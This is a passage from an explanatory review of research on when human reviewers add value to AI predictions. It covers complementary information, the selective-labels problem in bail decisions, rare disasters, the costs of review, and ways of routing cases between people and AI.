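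These results probably understate what the radiologists knew. Software had reduced their reports to labels marking each finding as positive, negative or uncertain, which lost most of the detail. The reports were also ordinary hospital records, whose writers weren't trying to predict a blood test.

For the deepfake experiment, Guo and colleagues also measured how much each hand-labelled video feature could add to people's judgements and to the AI's predictions. Knowing whether a face flickered added more to people's judgements, which suggests that the AI was already using this clue and people were missing it. Knowing whether someone in the video had dark skin added more to the AI's predictions, which suggests that people's judgements already reflected this feature more than the AI's predictions did.

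Seeing the AI's predictions didn't make people much better at using these features. Nearly every feature could still add about as much to their final answers as to their first ones, and people improved slightly only in using flickering faces. Guo and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI without processing the information in its predictions. But if people had copied the AI every time, their final answers would have held 65% of the attainable value, the same as its predictions. They held only about 30%. It seems more likely that people mixed the AI's predictions with their own weaker judgements, or followed it inconsistently.

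### Two equally accurate models

If complementary information matters in practice, people should get more help from an AI that has information they lack than from an equally accurate AI that has the same information they do. Guo and colleagues tested this in their house-price experiment. They showed participants six features of each house but disguised two, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales, so that participants could make little use of them.

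One model used all six features, with random noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the sale price. But for an ideal agent that already had people's own guesses, adding the first model's predictions reduced average error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second.

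Participants saw the predictions with no explanation, with a standard explanation called SHAP, or with SHAP and highlighting. SHAP shows how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. The highlighting marked features that gave the model information missing from people's typical guesses. The researchers had collected those guesses beforehand from a separate group. The table shows how many percentage points people's average error fell after they saw the prediction, with 95% intervals.

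| Explanation | Model with more complementary information | Model with less |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
| SHAP | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
| SHAP with highlighting | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |
| All groups together | 6.24 (5.99 to 6.50) | 5.96 (5.68 to 6.24) |

Guo and colleagues report that the model with more complementary information helped people more. But the overall difference between the models was only 0.28 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.555). Without the highlighting, people did slightly better with the other model.

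The evidence for the highlighting is stronger. With the more complementary model, it reduced errors by about one point more than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). With the other model, people who saw the highlighting improved least, perhaps because it directed their attention to information they already had. An organisation should therefore check how much its AI can add before using this kind of highlighting.

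The researchers also built the complementarity into the task by disguising two features, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. We therefore can't infer from the results how often an AI in real use has this sort of advantage, or whether people with real expertise to weigh against it would respond in the same way.

Existing data from four other tasks provide a rougher check. Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected 34,783 predictions from 1,088 people, who gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's advice. An ideal agent could gain most from the advice in judging art and detecting sarcasm, and people's errors fell most in those two tasks. But an ideal agent could gain more in a task based on census data than in one about cities, while people improved less than half as much in the census task as in the cities task. In all four tasks, people improved much less than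 an ideal agent could have.

### When the human and the AI know the same things

People may gain little from an AI because much of its advice repeats what they already know. Amin and colleagues model this with a pool of equally informative clues about the state. The human and the AI each have some of the clues, and they may have some in common. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has.

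An ideal agent knows how much the two sets of evidence overlap and doesn't count anything twice. Amin and colleagues compare this agent with a person who knows how accurate each source is but treats the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence. This person takes agreement as confirmation, even when they and the AI have only looked at the same test result.

Suppose the human has 12 clues, which halve the expected squared error from 1.00 to 0.50, and already knows two thirds of the AI's clues. The model's formulas then give these expected errors:

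| AI's clues | Already known to the human | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Ideal agent with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

With the weakest AI, the person does slightly worse than they would alone. The AI's advice would raise an ideal agent's score by 0.017, but double-counting lowers the person's score by 0.024. With the middle AI, the person does better than either would alone. With the strongest, the person does better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone.

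In the model, if less than half of what the human and the AI know overlaps, even a weak AI helps a person who ignores the overlap. With more overlap, a weak AI hurts such a person until it becomes accurate enough. Above a higher limit, three quarters in this example, the person with the AI can never do better than both the AI alone and the person alone. As long as there is some overlap and people never learn to allow for it, a good enough AI will eventually do better alone. An ideal agent would always gain something from the clues that only the human has.

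Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, because a better model draws more clues from the same pool. Their argument assumes that the model draws these clues at random. They note that a new sensor or type of data would change the overlap, and they haven't yet measured it in any real job.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that the errors humans and language models made in forecasting and social science were positively correlated. Telling the language model to focus on factors that others might have missed weakened the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Correlated errors make it risky to treat agreement between a reviewer and an AI as independent confirmation. They don't prove that the two relied on the same evidence, since some outcomes surprise everyone.

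### Showing reviewers what a recommendation misses

One way to reduce double-counting is to show people only what the recommendation has left out. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to do this. Given a recommendation and a relevant text, such as a radiology report, the model lists findings in the text that the recommendation doesn't already reflect.

To create the training data, another language model identifies the findings that appear across a large collection of texts. A statistical model then estimates how the findings and the recommendation together predict the outcome. For each case, ComplLLM learns to pick the smallest set of findings that adds the most to the ideal agent's payoff. A second round of training rewards findings in proportion to how much they add to that payoff, and gives no reward for findings that aren't in the text.

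Guo and colleagues tested ComplLLM with 232 people, who each judged whether 28 conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The right answer was the majority view of a large group of annotators, and the recommendation came from one demographic group among them. Each person judged seven conversations with each of four kinds of help:

| Help in addition to the recommendation | Accuracy | 95% interval |
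|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| Findings from a method that ignores the recommendation | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| A direct prediction from a strong model | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |
| Findings from ComplLLM | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |

The direct prediction was in theory the most informative kind of help, but it didn't improve people's accuracy. ComplLLM's findings raised accuracy by 11 points. That is a large gain, but people started out no better than chance, and the test covered only 28 conversations and a question whose "right" answer is a majority opinion. The gain may not carry over to experienced reviewers who start from a much higher level.

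The only evidence from experts comes from interviews with a cardiologist and an internist, who reviewed six cases between them and mostly thought the findings made medical sense. The cardiologist noticed that ComplLLM had missed one patient's history of heart problems, and both doctors considered one finding only half relevant. The study didn't measure whether the findings improved their diagnoses.

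Guo and colleagues also gave ComplLLM's findings to a language model predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. The model's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.9%, even though it already had the full human reviews that the findings came from. An ideal agent would have gained nothing, because the findings contained no new information. Real decision-makers can still benefit when someone picks out the important parts of a text they already have.

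A simulation suggests that showing people less information can also help. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) used data on about 1,500 homes and modelled a buyer who uses the highlighted features without considering why the algorithm chose them. Choosing up to ten features to suit each home cut the buyer's loss by more than half compared with showing the same ten every time. It also led to a smaller loss than showing all 43 features. No real buyers took part, so the result depends on the model of how people update their beliefs.

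Which information counts as missing depends on the AI's recommendation, so an organisation that replaces its AI would have to retrain ComplLLM. The method also discards findings that appear too rarely in the training data for it to estimate their value. This is a serious drawback in a tool for assisting reviewers, because an AI may also be weakest on rare cases, where a reviewer could add the most value.

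## When payoffs, outcomes or the reviewer's knowledge are uncertain

To calculate a benchmark, a researcher needs to know how good or bad each outcome is, what information the reviewer had, and how every case turned out. The past cases also have to resemble future ones. Real data often don't meet all of these conditions, and the benchmark may then be too high, too low or impossible to determine.

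### Disputed payoffs

Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a tumour.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed tumours | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 20 | 70 |
| Right answers | 960 | 920 |
| Total loss if every mistake costs 1 | 40 | 80 |
| Total loss if a missed tumour costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | 220 | 170 |

Reviewer A makes half as many mistakes as Reviewer B, but B is the better choice if a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm. They tie when a miss is five times as bad. The hospital can therefore choose between them by agreeing on whether a miss is worse than five false alarms, without settling on an exact ratio.

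By the same reasoning, the team in the running example could still outperform the AI, even though it makes 216 mistakes to the AI's 200. If the team has 30 fewer misses and 46 more false alarms than the AI, it performs better whenever a miss is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

A yes-or-no answer reflects both what a reviewer knows and how cautious they are. Reviewer B may know no more than Reviewer A but say "yes" at a lower probability. Asking for probabilities separates knowledge from caution, and it works under any payoff rule because each one has a matching proper scoring rule. The reviewer states a probability, the researcher takes the best action at that probability, and the reviewer receives the original payoff for that action. Misreporting can't raise the reviewer's expected score because an honest report already leads the researcher to the best action given what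 the reviewer believes.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, a biopsy has a payoff of 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, while doing no biopsy has a fixed payoff in between, say 0.3. A biopsy is then the better choice when the probability of disease is above 30%. The matching scoring rule gives a score of 0.3 for any stated probability below 30%. For any stated probability above 30%, it gives 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise.

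When the state is yes or no, an ideal agent's payoff under any other payoff rule is a weighted mix of its payoffs under single-threshold rules like this one. So if the agent does at least as well with one source of information as with another at every threshold from 0 to 1, it does at least as well under every payoff rule. Statisticians then call the first source "Blackwell more informative" than the second.

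The Vision Transformer passed this test against the four other chest X-ray models when Guo and colleagues moved the threshold one percentage point at a time. A hospital choosing among the five would therefore not need to decide first how harmful a missed diagnosis is. However, the lead was narrow and might not hold at every threshold in a different sample of patients.

If the ranking flips, neither source is better in general. For Reviewers A and B, it flips at a threshold of one sixth, where a miss is as bad as five false alarms. The researcher should report that point and ask which ratios of harm people consider reasonable. If those ratios all fall on one side of it, the dispute doesn't affect the choice. If they fall on both sides, more data of the same kind won't settle the dispute, because it is about values. The hospital might also use different reviewers for different patients, since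 doctors penalise a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older people.

Guo and colleagues also suggest a worst-case figure, the lowest value that the information has at any threshold. This isn't much use when calculated over every threshold, because the best action at thresholds close to 0 or 1 is nearly always the same whatever the signal shows, so the lowest value will be about zero even for excellent information. The figure is more informative if the researcher calculates it only over the thresholds that people dispute.

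### Private information

A doctor who knows things that the dataset leaves out can beat an ideal agent that has only the dataset.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records and 300 of them have a disease. An agent with only the records must treat them all alike, so it says "no" every time and is right in 700 cases. The doctor, who has met the patients, answers as follows:

| Doctor's answer | Patients | Have the disease |
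|---|---|---|
| Yes | 250 | 150 |
| No | 750 | 150 |

The doctor is right in 750 cases, 50 more than the supposed ceiling.

In their paper on explanations, Guo and colleagues treat the human's decision as evidence of what the human knew, an idea borrowed from economic models in which people's actions reveal their private information. If adding that decision to the recorded features raises the ideal agent's payoff, the human knew something the dataset lacks, and the higher payoff becomes the new ceiling. In this example, the ceiling rises from 700 to 750.

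The new ceiling may still be too low, because a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what the doctor noticed. Suppose the doctor moderately suspected disease in 100 of the patients who got a "no", and 60 of those 100 had it. An ideal agent that knew about these suspicions would say "yes" to all 100 and be right in 770 cases overall. Asking the doctor for a probability would reveal these suspicions. A first answer also can't reflect what the doctor learns later, for example by asking the patient another question after seeing the AI's warning, so the same test is worth running on the final answers.

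When experts' decisions are poorly recorded, the experts can look as if they know nothing. In Guo and colleagues' chest X-ray example, the researchers produced the "human" decisions by applying fixed rules to labels that software had generated from radiologists' reports. The patient information was worth about as much to an ideal agent that already had these decisions as to one without them, which suggests that the decisions contained almost no useful information. Because no doctor made those decisions, the result is weak evidence about what the radiologists knew.

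### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court never finds out whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI would have rejected an applicant the loan officers approved, but there were no such records for applicants the officers had rejected and the AI would have approved, because they never received loans.

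One response is to fill in the missing outcomes, for example by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like similar defendants who went free. That assumption fails if judges detained people for good reasons that the records omit. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares several methods of handling the missing outcomes, all of which rely on assumptions that nobody could check. It finds that the choice of method can affect results at least as much as the choice of model.

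*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses differences between judges instead. Courts often assign cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and has an algorithm detain the 10 it rates as riskiest. The researcher can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80 without any missing outcomes.

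This tests an algorithm that adds detentions to a lenient judge's decisions, not one that decides every case. According to *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022), it can show that judges made mistakes only if we also assume that they all have the same priorities and private information, and that their priorities don't depend on who the defendant is.

Rambachan drops those assumptions and examines each New York City judge separately. But with no assumptions at all, no decision counts as a mistake, because a judge who detains an apparently safe defendant may know or care about something that isn't in the data. Rambachan therefore makes the weaker assumptions that some characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, matter to the judge only as clues to whether the defendant will appear, and that near-random assignment limits what the missing outcomes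 could have been.

To see how those limits work, suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants of a certain kind, and 18 of them miss court. If all 100 had been released, between 18 and 28 would have missed court. A strict judge releases only 60 of 100 similar defendants, and 9 of them miss court. So between 9 and 19 of the 40 defendants the strict judge detained would have missed court if released, or at most 48% of them.

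Suppose the strict judge also releases defendants of another kind, 60% of whom miss court. The judge is then releasing riskier people while detaining safer ones. If the two kinds differ only in characteristics that serve as clues to risk, neither private information nor unusual priorities could justify this.

By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. They responded too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. In simulations, Rambachan replaced these judges with an algorithm only for defendants at the two extremes. Even under the least favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes, this did at least as well as the judges and up to 20% better. Replacing the judges in every case did up to 25% worse for some ways of weighing missed court dates against detention. These results support limiting what judges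 review more than they support removing judges, but they depend on treating the right characteristics only as clues.

### Randomising the advice

Unlike those two studies, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, tests what happens when judges receive advice from an AI. It reports a randomised study of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. Defendants didn't know whether the judge had seen the score, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

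The researchers call cash bail unnecessary if the person would not have committed a new crime after release on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this for people who had to post bail, but randomisation still makes it possible to compare the two groups. The numbers here are invented:

| Out of 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 590 |
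| Cash bail, would have committed a new crime | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cash bail, would not have | Unknown | Unknown |

Because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would commit no new crime if released. With the AI, 10 fewer of these people were released, so 10 more must have been given cash bail. The AI has therefore prevented 10 releases that would have led to a crime and caused 10 unnecessary bail decisions. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the AI has made no difference overall, even though the total number of unnecessary bail decisions is unknown.

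This doesn't work for the AI alone, because the AI never made the final decision. The difficult cases are those where the judge imposed bail and the AI would have released the person. An earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports 70 such cases among the 948 in which the judge had the AI's advice, or 7.4%. If all 70 people would have committed a new crime if released, the judge was right every time, and if none would have, the AI was. The difference between their error rates could therefore vary by about 15 percentage points, twice 7.4. The researchers narrow this range by combining data from the cases with and without the AI's advice.

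In the real data, the judge's decision differed from the AI's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 24% when the judge had, so the advice had some influence. But it didn't significantly change the judge's overall error rate, the rate of unnecessary bail or the rate of releases followed by a new crime.

The AI alone would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge, whether or not the judge had its advice. The AI and the judge didn't differ clearly in how often they would release someone who then committed a new crime. The judge alone was the better choice if unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as such a release. Below that ratio the data didn't show which was better, so the AI alone wasn't clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. The language model Llama 3, given the same information, was also harsher than the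 judge.

The researchers also looked for when showing the judge the advice would help. Under the best rule they found, the judge would see it only for defendants with several high risk scores, which lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

These interim results come from one county and about 40% of the trial's cases. They cover a simple scoring formula and an old language model, so they are weak evidence of what a stronger AI could do. The analysis judges each decision only by what would have happened after release, and ignores any effect that bail itself has on the person's behaviour.

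The design can show whether advice improves a judge's decisions, but not how close those decisions come to the adoption benchmark, because calculating that distance requires the missing outcomes and the judge's own first answers.

### Rare disasters

Even with complete records, most of a reviewer's value can go unseen if it comes from preventing rare disasters. In the running example, the reviewer makes 16 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than the AI alone. Suppose those mistakes are minor and each reduces the payoff by 1, but the reviewer also prevents one disaster in every 10,000 cases, and each disaster would reduce the payoff by 1,000. Per 1,000 cases, the reviewer then adds an average of 100 by preventing disasters and loses 16 through minor mistakes, for a net gain of 84.

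A study of 1,000 cases would probably miss this. It has about a 90% chance of containing no disaster for the reviewer to prevent, in which case it would give an estimate of −16 for the reviewer's net value. If it contained one, the estimate would be 984. Over many studies the estimates would average 84, the correct value, but no single study would come close to it. The bootstrap can't fix this, because it can't draw a disaster that isn't in the sample.

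The number of cases needed depends on what the researcher wants to establish. The chance of seeing at least one prevented disaster in n cases is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 cases. Other goals need many more:

| Goal | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing at least one prevented disaster | 30,000 |
| Estimate how often the reviewer prevents one, to within about 50% | 150,000 |
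| 80% chance of a significant difference in a randomised trial with and without the reviewer | 160,000 |

The last figure assumes that the AI alone causes one disaster per 10,000 cases and the reviewer prevents them all. If the AI causes two per 10,000 and the reviewer prevents one of them, the trial needs about 470,000 cases. The first two goals need fewer cases because the researcher can check in each case whether the reviewer overruled a disastrous recommendation.

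A study with no disasters is also weak evidence that they don't happen. After 1,000 cases without one, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the rate in this example.

A cheaper approach is to plant disastrous recommendations among a reviewer's test cases. If the reviewer catches 160 out of 200, the catch rate is about 80%, give or take 6 percentage points. The expected saving per case is then the frequency of such errors times the catch rate times the loss each one would cause. The frequency has to come from another source, such as incident records, and doubling it doubles the estimated saving. Reviewers may also be more alert in a test full of errors than in a job where they see one every few years. The test also covers only the kinds of disaster that someone has already thought of.

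### Changing conditions

A benchmark applies only to the mix of cases it is based on, so the reviewer's value can change when that mix changes, even if the reviewer and the AI behave as before.

In the running example, 200 of the 1,000 cases are unusual. The AI is right in 87.5% of routine cases but only 50% of unusual ones. The reviewer, who sees the AI's advice, is right in 84% of routine cases and 56% of unusual ones. If unusual cases become more common and these rates stay the same, the results out of 1,000 are:

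| Unusual cases | Unaided human | AI alone | Reviewer with AI | Adoption benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 700 | 800 | 784 | 840 |
| 400 | 700 | 725 | 728 | 805 |
| 600 | 700 | 650 | 672 | 770 |

With 400 unusual cases, the reviewer who previously did worse than the AI now narrowly beats it, and the maximum gain from choosing between the two answers doubles from 40 to 80. With 600, the reviewer clearly beats the AI, but someone who never saw the AI's advice would do even better.

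An organisation that expects such a change can recalculate the benchmark by giving each kind of case its new weight. This works only for kinds of case already on record, and only if accuracy within each kind stays the same. If the AI begins to fail in a new way, or the organisation replaces it, the old rates no longer apply. The organisation then won't know how much the reviewer is adding until it has collected enough new first judgements and outcomes.

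## Deciding whether the reviewer is worth keeping

After measuring its reviewer against these benchmarks, an organisation has to decide whether to keep the reviewer, train them, give them different cases, or let the AI decide alone. A reviewer may be able to add value but not do so in practice, and even the value they do add may be worth less than they cost.

| Finding | Test | In the running example | Decision it supports |
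|---|---|---|---|
| Could add value | Benchmark above the better-alone baseline | Yes, 840 against 800 | Try training or a different workflow |
| Does add value | Team above the AI alone | No, 784 against 800 | Prefer the team to the AI alone, if reviews are free |
| Pays | Prevented errors cost more than the reviews | No | Fund the reviews |

A benchmark above the baseline justifies a pilot or a training course, but it isn't a reason to keep paying for the present arrangement.

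A randomised study of doctors shows how far a reviewer's actual contribution can fall short of what they could add. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 US physicians to write management plans for cases that generalists had referred to specialists. Each physician handled six cases: two without AI, two with the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. The plans were better with AI, but the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4. The physicians knew useful things that the AI had missed, but left out too much of what it had found. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, which may have penalised physicians who write briefly.

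### What a review costs

If an error costs 500 and a review costs 15, reviews have to prevent 3 errors per 100 cases to break even, because 15/500 = 0.03.

An ideal reviewer who checks all 1,000 cases costs 15,000 and saves 20,000 by preventing 40 errors, for a profit of 5,000. But all 40 errors are among the 200 unusual cases, so the other 800 reviews cost 12,000 and prevent nothing. Reviewing only the unusual cases prevents the same 40 errors for 3,000.

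The actual reviewer makes 16 more errors than the AI alone. Those errors cost 8,000 and the reviews cost 15,000, so the organisation loses 23,000 per 1,000 cases. It should retrain the reviewer, reroute them to other cases, or remove them. The accuracy rates from earlier sections show what each choice would be worth, before any cost of training:

| Arrangement | Right out of 1,000 | Cost of reviews | Net gain over the AI alone |
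|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Present reviewer, every case | 784 | 15,000 | −23,000 |
| Present reviewer, unusual cases only | 812 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Retrained reviewer, every case | 814 | 15,000 | −8,000 |
| Retrained reviewer, unusual cases only | 828 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| Unaided person decides the unusual cases | 840 | 3,000 | 17,000 |

Rerouting helps even if the reviewer learns nothing. The reviewer is right in 112 of the unusual cases and the AI in 100, so the same reviewer goes from losing money to making money.

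The retrained reviewer from the earlier section, who learned where the AI is weak, adds value because they beat the AI when they review everything. But they prevent only 14 errors per 1,000 reviews, and they would need to prevent 30 to break even.

The arrangement in the last row reaches the benchmark without requiring any skill at judging the AI's advice. When the human and the AI disagree about an unusual case, the human's answer is always the best choice, so hiding the AI's answer loses nothing and removes the temptation to follow it. This assumes that software can flag the unusual cases and that people stay as accurate when every case they see is unusual.

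Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), derive a general break-even rule for a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case from scratch. Say a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −β, and solving the case costs λ. If the AI is right with probability h and the person with probability a, the expected payoffs are

- accept: h − (1 − h)β
- solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ

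Accepting the AI's answer is at least as good as taking over when h ≥ a − λ/(1 + β), where h is the AI's chance of being right. In the running example, a is 0.70 and λ/(1 + β), the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, is 0.03, so the threshold is 67%. The AI's chance of being right is 87.5% in routine cases and 50% in unusual ones, so the person should take over only in the unusual cases.

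The rule assumes that the AI's stated confidence is reliable and that the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. If cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for the reviewer, the rule will send the reviewer too many cases.

Reviews may not get faster as the AI improves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians checked AI drafts for 24 cases and rated the drafts 4.86 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant their own usual standard. They reported no real time savings, because they were responsible for the reports and had to verify everything. The study is tiny, but the problem is general, because a better AI leaves fewer errors to catch. If each check takes as long as before, the reviewer spends more time for each error prevented.

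### Sending selected cases to people

Few organisations have a label that marks the cases worth reviewing, but many have an AI that gives a probability with each answer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) use those probabilities to decide which cases people should get. They call their method a "sufficient-statistic approach" because one curve summarises everything the designer needs to know about how people behave. The curve, V(x), is the share of cases people get right after seeing the AI assign probability x to "true".

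The method has four steps:

1. Calibrate the AI's probabilities against known outcomes.
2. Show people the AI's probabilities and record how often they are right at each level. This gives V(x).
3. Compare V(x) with the AI's own accuracy, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.
4. Send people the cases where V(x) is higher and let the AI decide the rest.

Averaging accuracy across the probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the expected accuracy of any such arrangement, including ones nobody has tried. This works only if people's accuracy depends on the probability they see and not on how the system selected their cases.

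Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 members of the public each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They saw the probability that GPT-4o, then a leading model, gave for each statement, and could look things up online. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had copied the AI.

That near-tie came from two opposite effects. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, well above the AI's chance-level accuracy. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI. They also spent less time on those cases, about 40% less when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was completely uncertain.

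In the second stage, the researchers tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants. The table shows four of them. The fifth showed probabilities as three broad levels, which worked about as well as showing the exact values.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
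| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The best arrangement beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, since showing people the AI's probability in the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. A statistical model that combined people's answers with the AI's as well as possible scored 75.3%, so there was little left to gain from closer collaboration.

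The experiment also suggests what retraining should cover. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own judgement would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1. Such people need to see their own track record more than the AI's. In an earlier study, however, radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident, so an organisation should find out which problem its own reviewers have before it pays for training.

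**Asking only some questions.** A review can also be selective within a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, split the assessment of a research paper into ten aspects, such as clarity and originality. An AI scores all ten, and a person judges only a few. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about an aspect is

(weight of the human's judgement in predicting the outcome)² × (variation in that judgement that the AI's scores can't predict).

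This is close to complementary information value for numerical estimates. It also explains why disagreement is a poor guide to which cases people should review. An AI that always scores clarity two points too high will often disagree with people, but subtracting two points corrects the error without their help.

The researchers tried the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and predicted each paper's average reviewer score on a ten-point scale. A model fitted to GPT-5-mini's scores alone was off by about 0.70 points. Adding human judgements on three aspects cut the error to 0.475, about the same as adding them on all ten (0.481). Asking humans about the aspects with the largest expected disagreement did clearly worse.

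The rule always chose the same three aspects (whether the evidence supports the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed list would have worked as well. No reviewers took part. A language model extracted the "human" judgements from old reviews, which also supplied the scores to predict, and this overlap inflates the results. Tan and colleagues don't claim that the method saves hours, because someone who answers three questions about a paper still has to read it.

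**Using a second person as tie-breaker.** In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

The simulations used ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions and paired people's unaided answers in every possible way. Having a second person break ties between the first person and the AI beat the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice, in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received the advice switched to it. The tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, less often than people who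 received the advice, but the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

The design needs people who are reasonably good at the task. In three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance, the design did worse than giving people the AI's advice with an explanation or an accuracy figure. It also needs more people, because 22% to 49% of cases went to a tie-breaker, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled staff for that role. With a high performer as tie-breaker, accuracy was 5.6 to 17 points higher than with AI advice, and the gains were largest for weak first judges.

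This design can beat the usual arrangement and still do worse than the AI alone. With the average tie-breaking rates above, the running example would yield 600 + 200 × 0.71 + 100 × 0.47 = 789 right answers, compared with 784 for the present reviewer and 800 for the AI. It would take 1,300 human judgements, costing 19,500. Including the 11 extra errors, the organisation would lose 25,000 compared with using the AI alone, slightly more than it loses now. The design makes more sense where a person has to approve every decision anyway, or where people are nearly as good as the AI.

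### When the model improves and the reviewer doesn't

A randomised trial at Yale provides the clearest evidence that reviewers can cancel out a model's progress. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic work tasks and assigned them one of 13 language models or none. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more raised the participant's pay from $15 to $30.

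For tasks of analysis and writing, Merali also had the models' own answers graded. People without AI averaged 3.52.

| | Model alone | Person using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0 to 6.0 | About 4.3 |

The models' own grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, but the grades of people using the models showed no trend. People improved the weaker models' work and made the strongest models' work worse. Merali's explanation is that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own, and pull anything much better back towards their own level.

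However, the participants weren't quite reviewers, because they used a chatbot to do a task and could take as much or as little from it as they liked. Some may never have got an answer from it as good as the one the model gave on its own. The tasks were short, and most participants came from an online research panel. Better models also still saved time. Across all the tasks, each year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8%, so an employer would have got similar work sooner.

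Other trials show that people don't always cap quality. In Merali's earlier translation experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the grades of people using AI rose by 0.25 points on a 7-point scale for every tenfold increase in computing power.

The 69 participants in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* beat the AI alone when they saw its recommendation and reasoning and then placed the orders themselves. They helped most when the AI misread the situation, for example by failing to notice that a shipment had never arrived. When the AI placed the orders and people could only give it general guidance every four rounds, they scored 0.464 together, no better than the 0.482 the AI scored alone.

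Teams could average a higher score than the AI even if no individual beat both the AI and their own unaided score. This could happen if weak players copied the AI and strong ones ignored it. Nobody played the same game both with and without the AI, so the researchers compared the spread of scores across the groups. They calculated that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the game, must have done better with the AI than they or the AI would have done alone.

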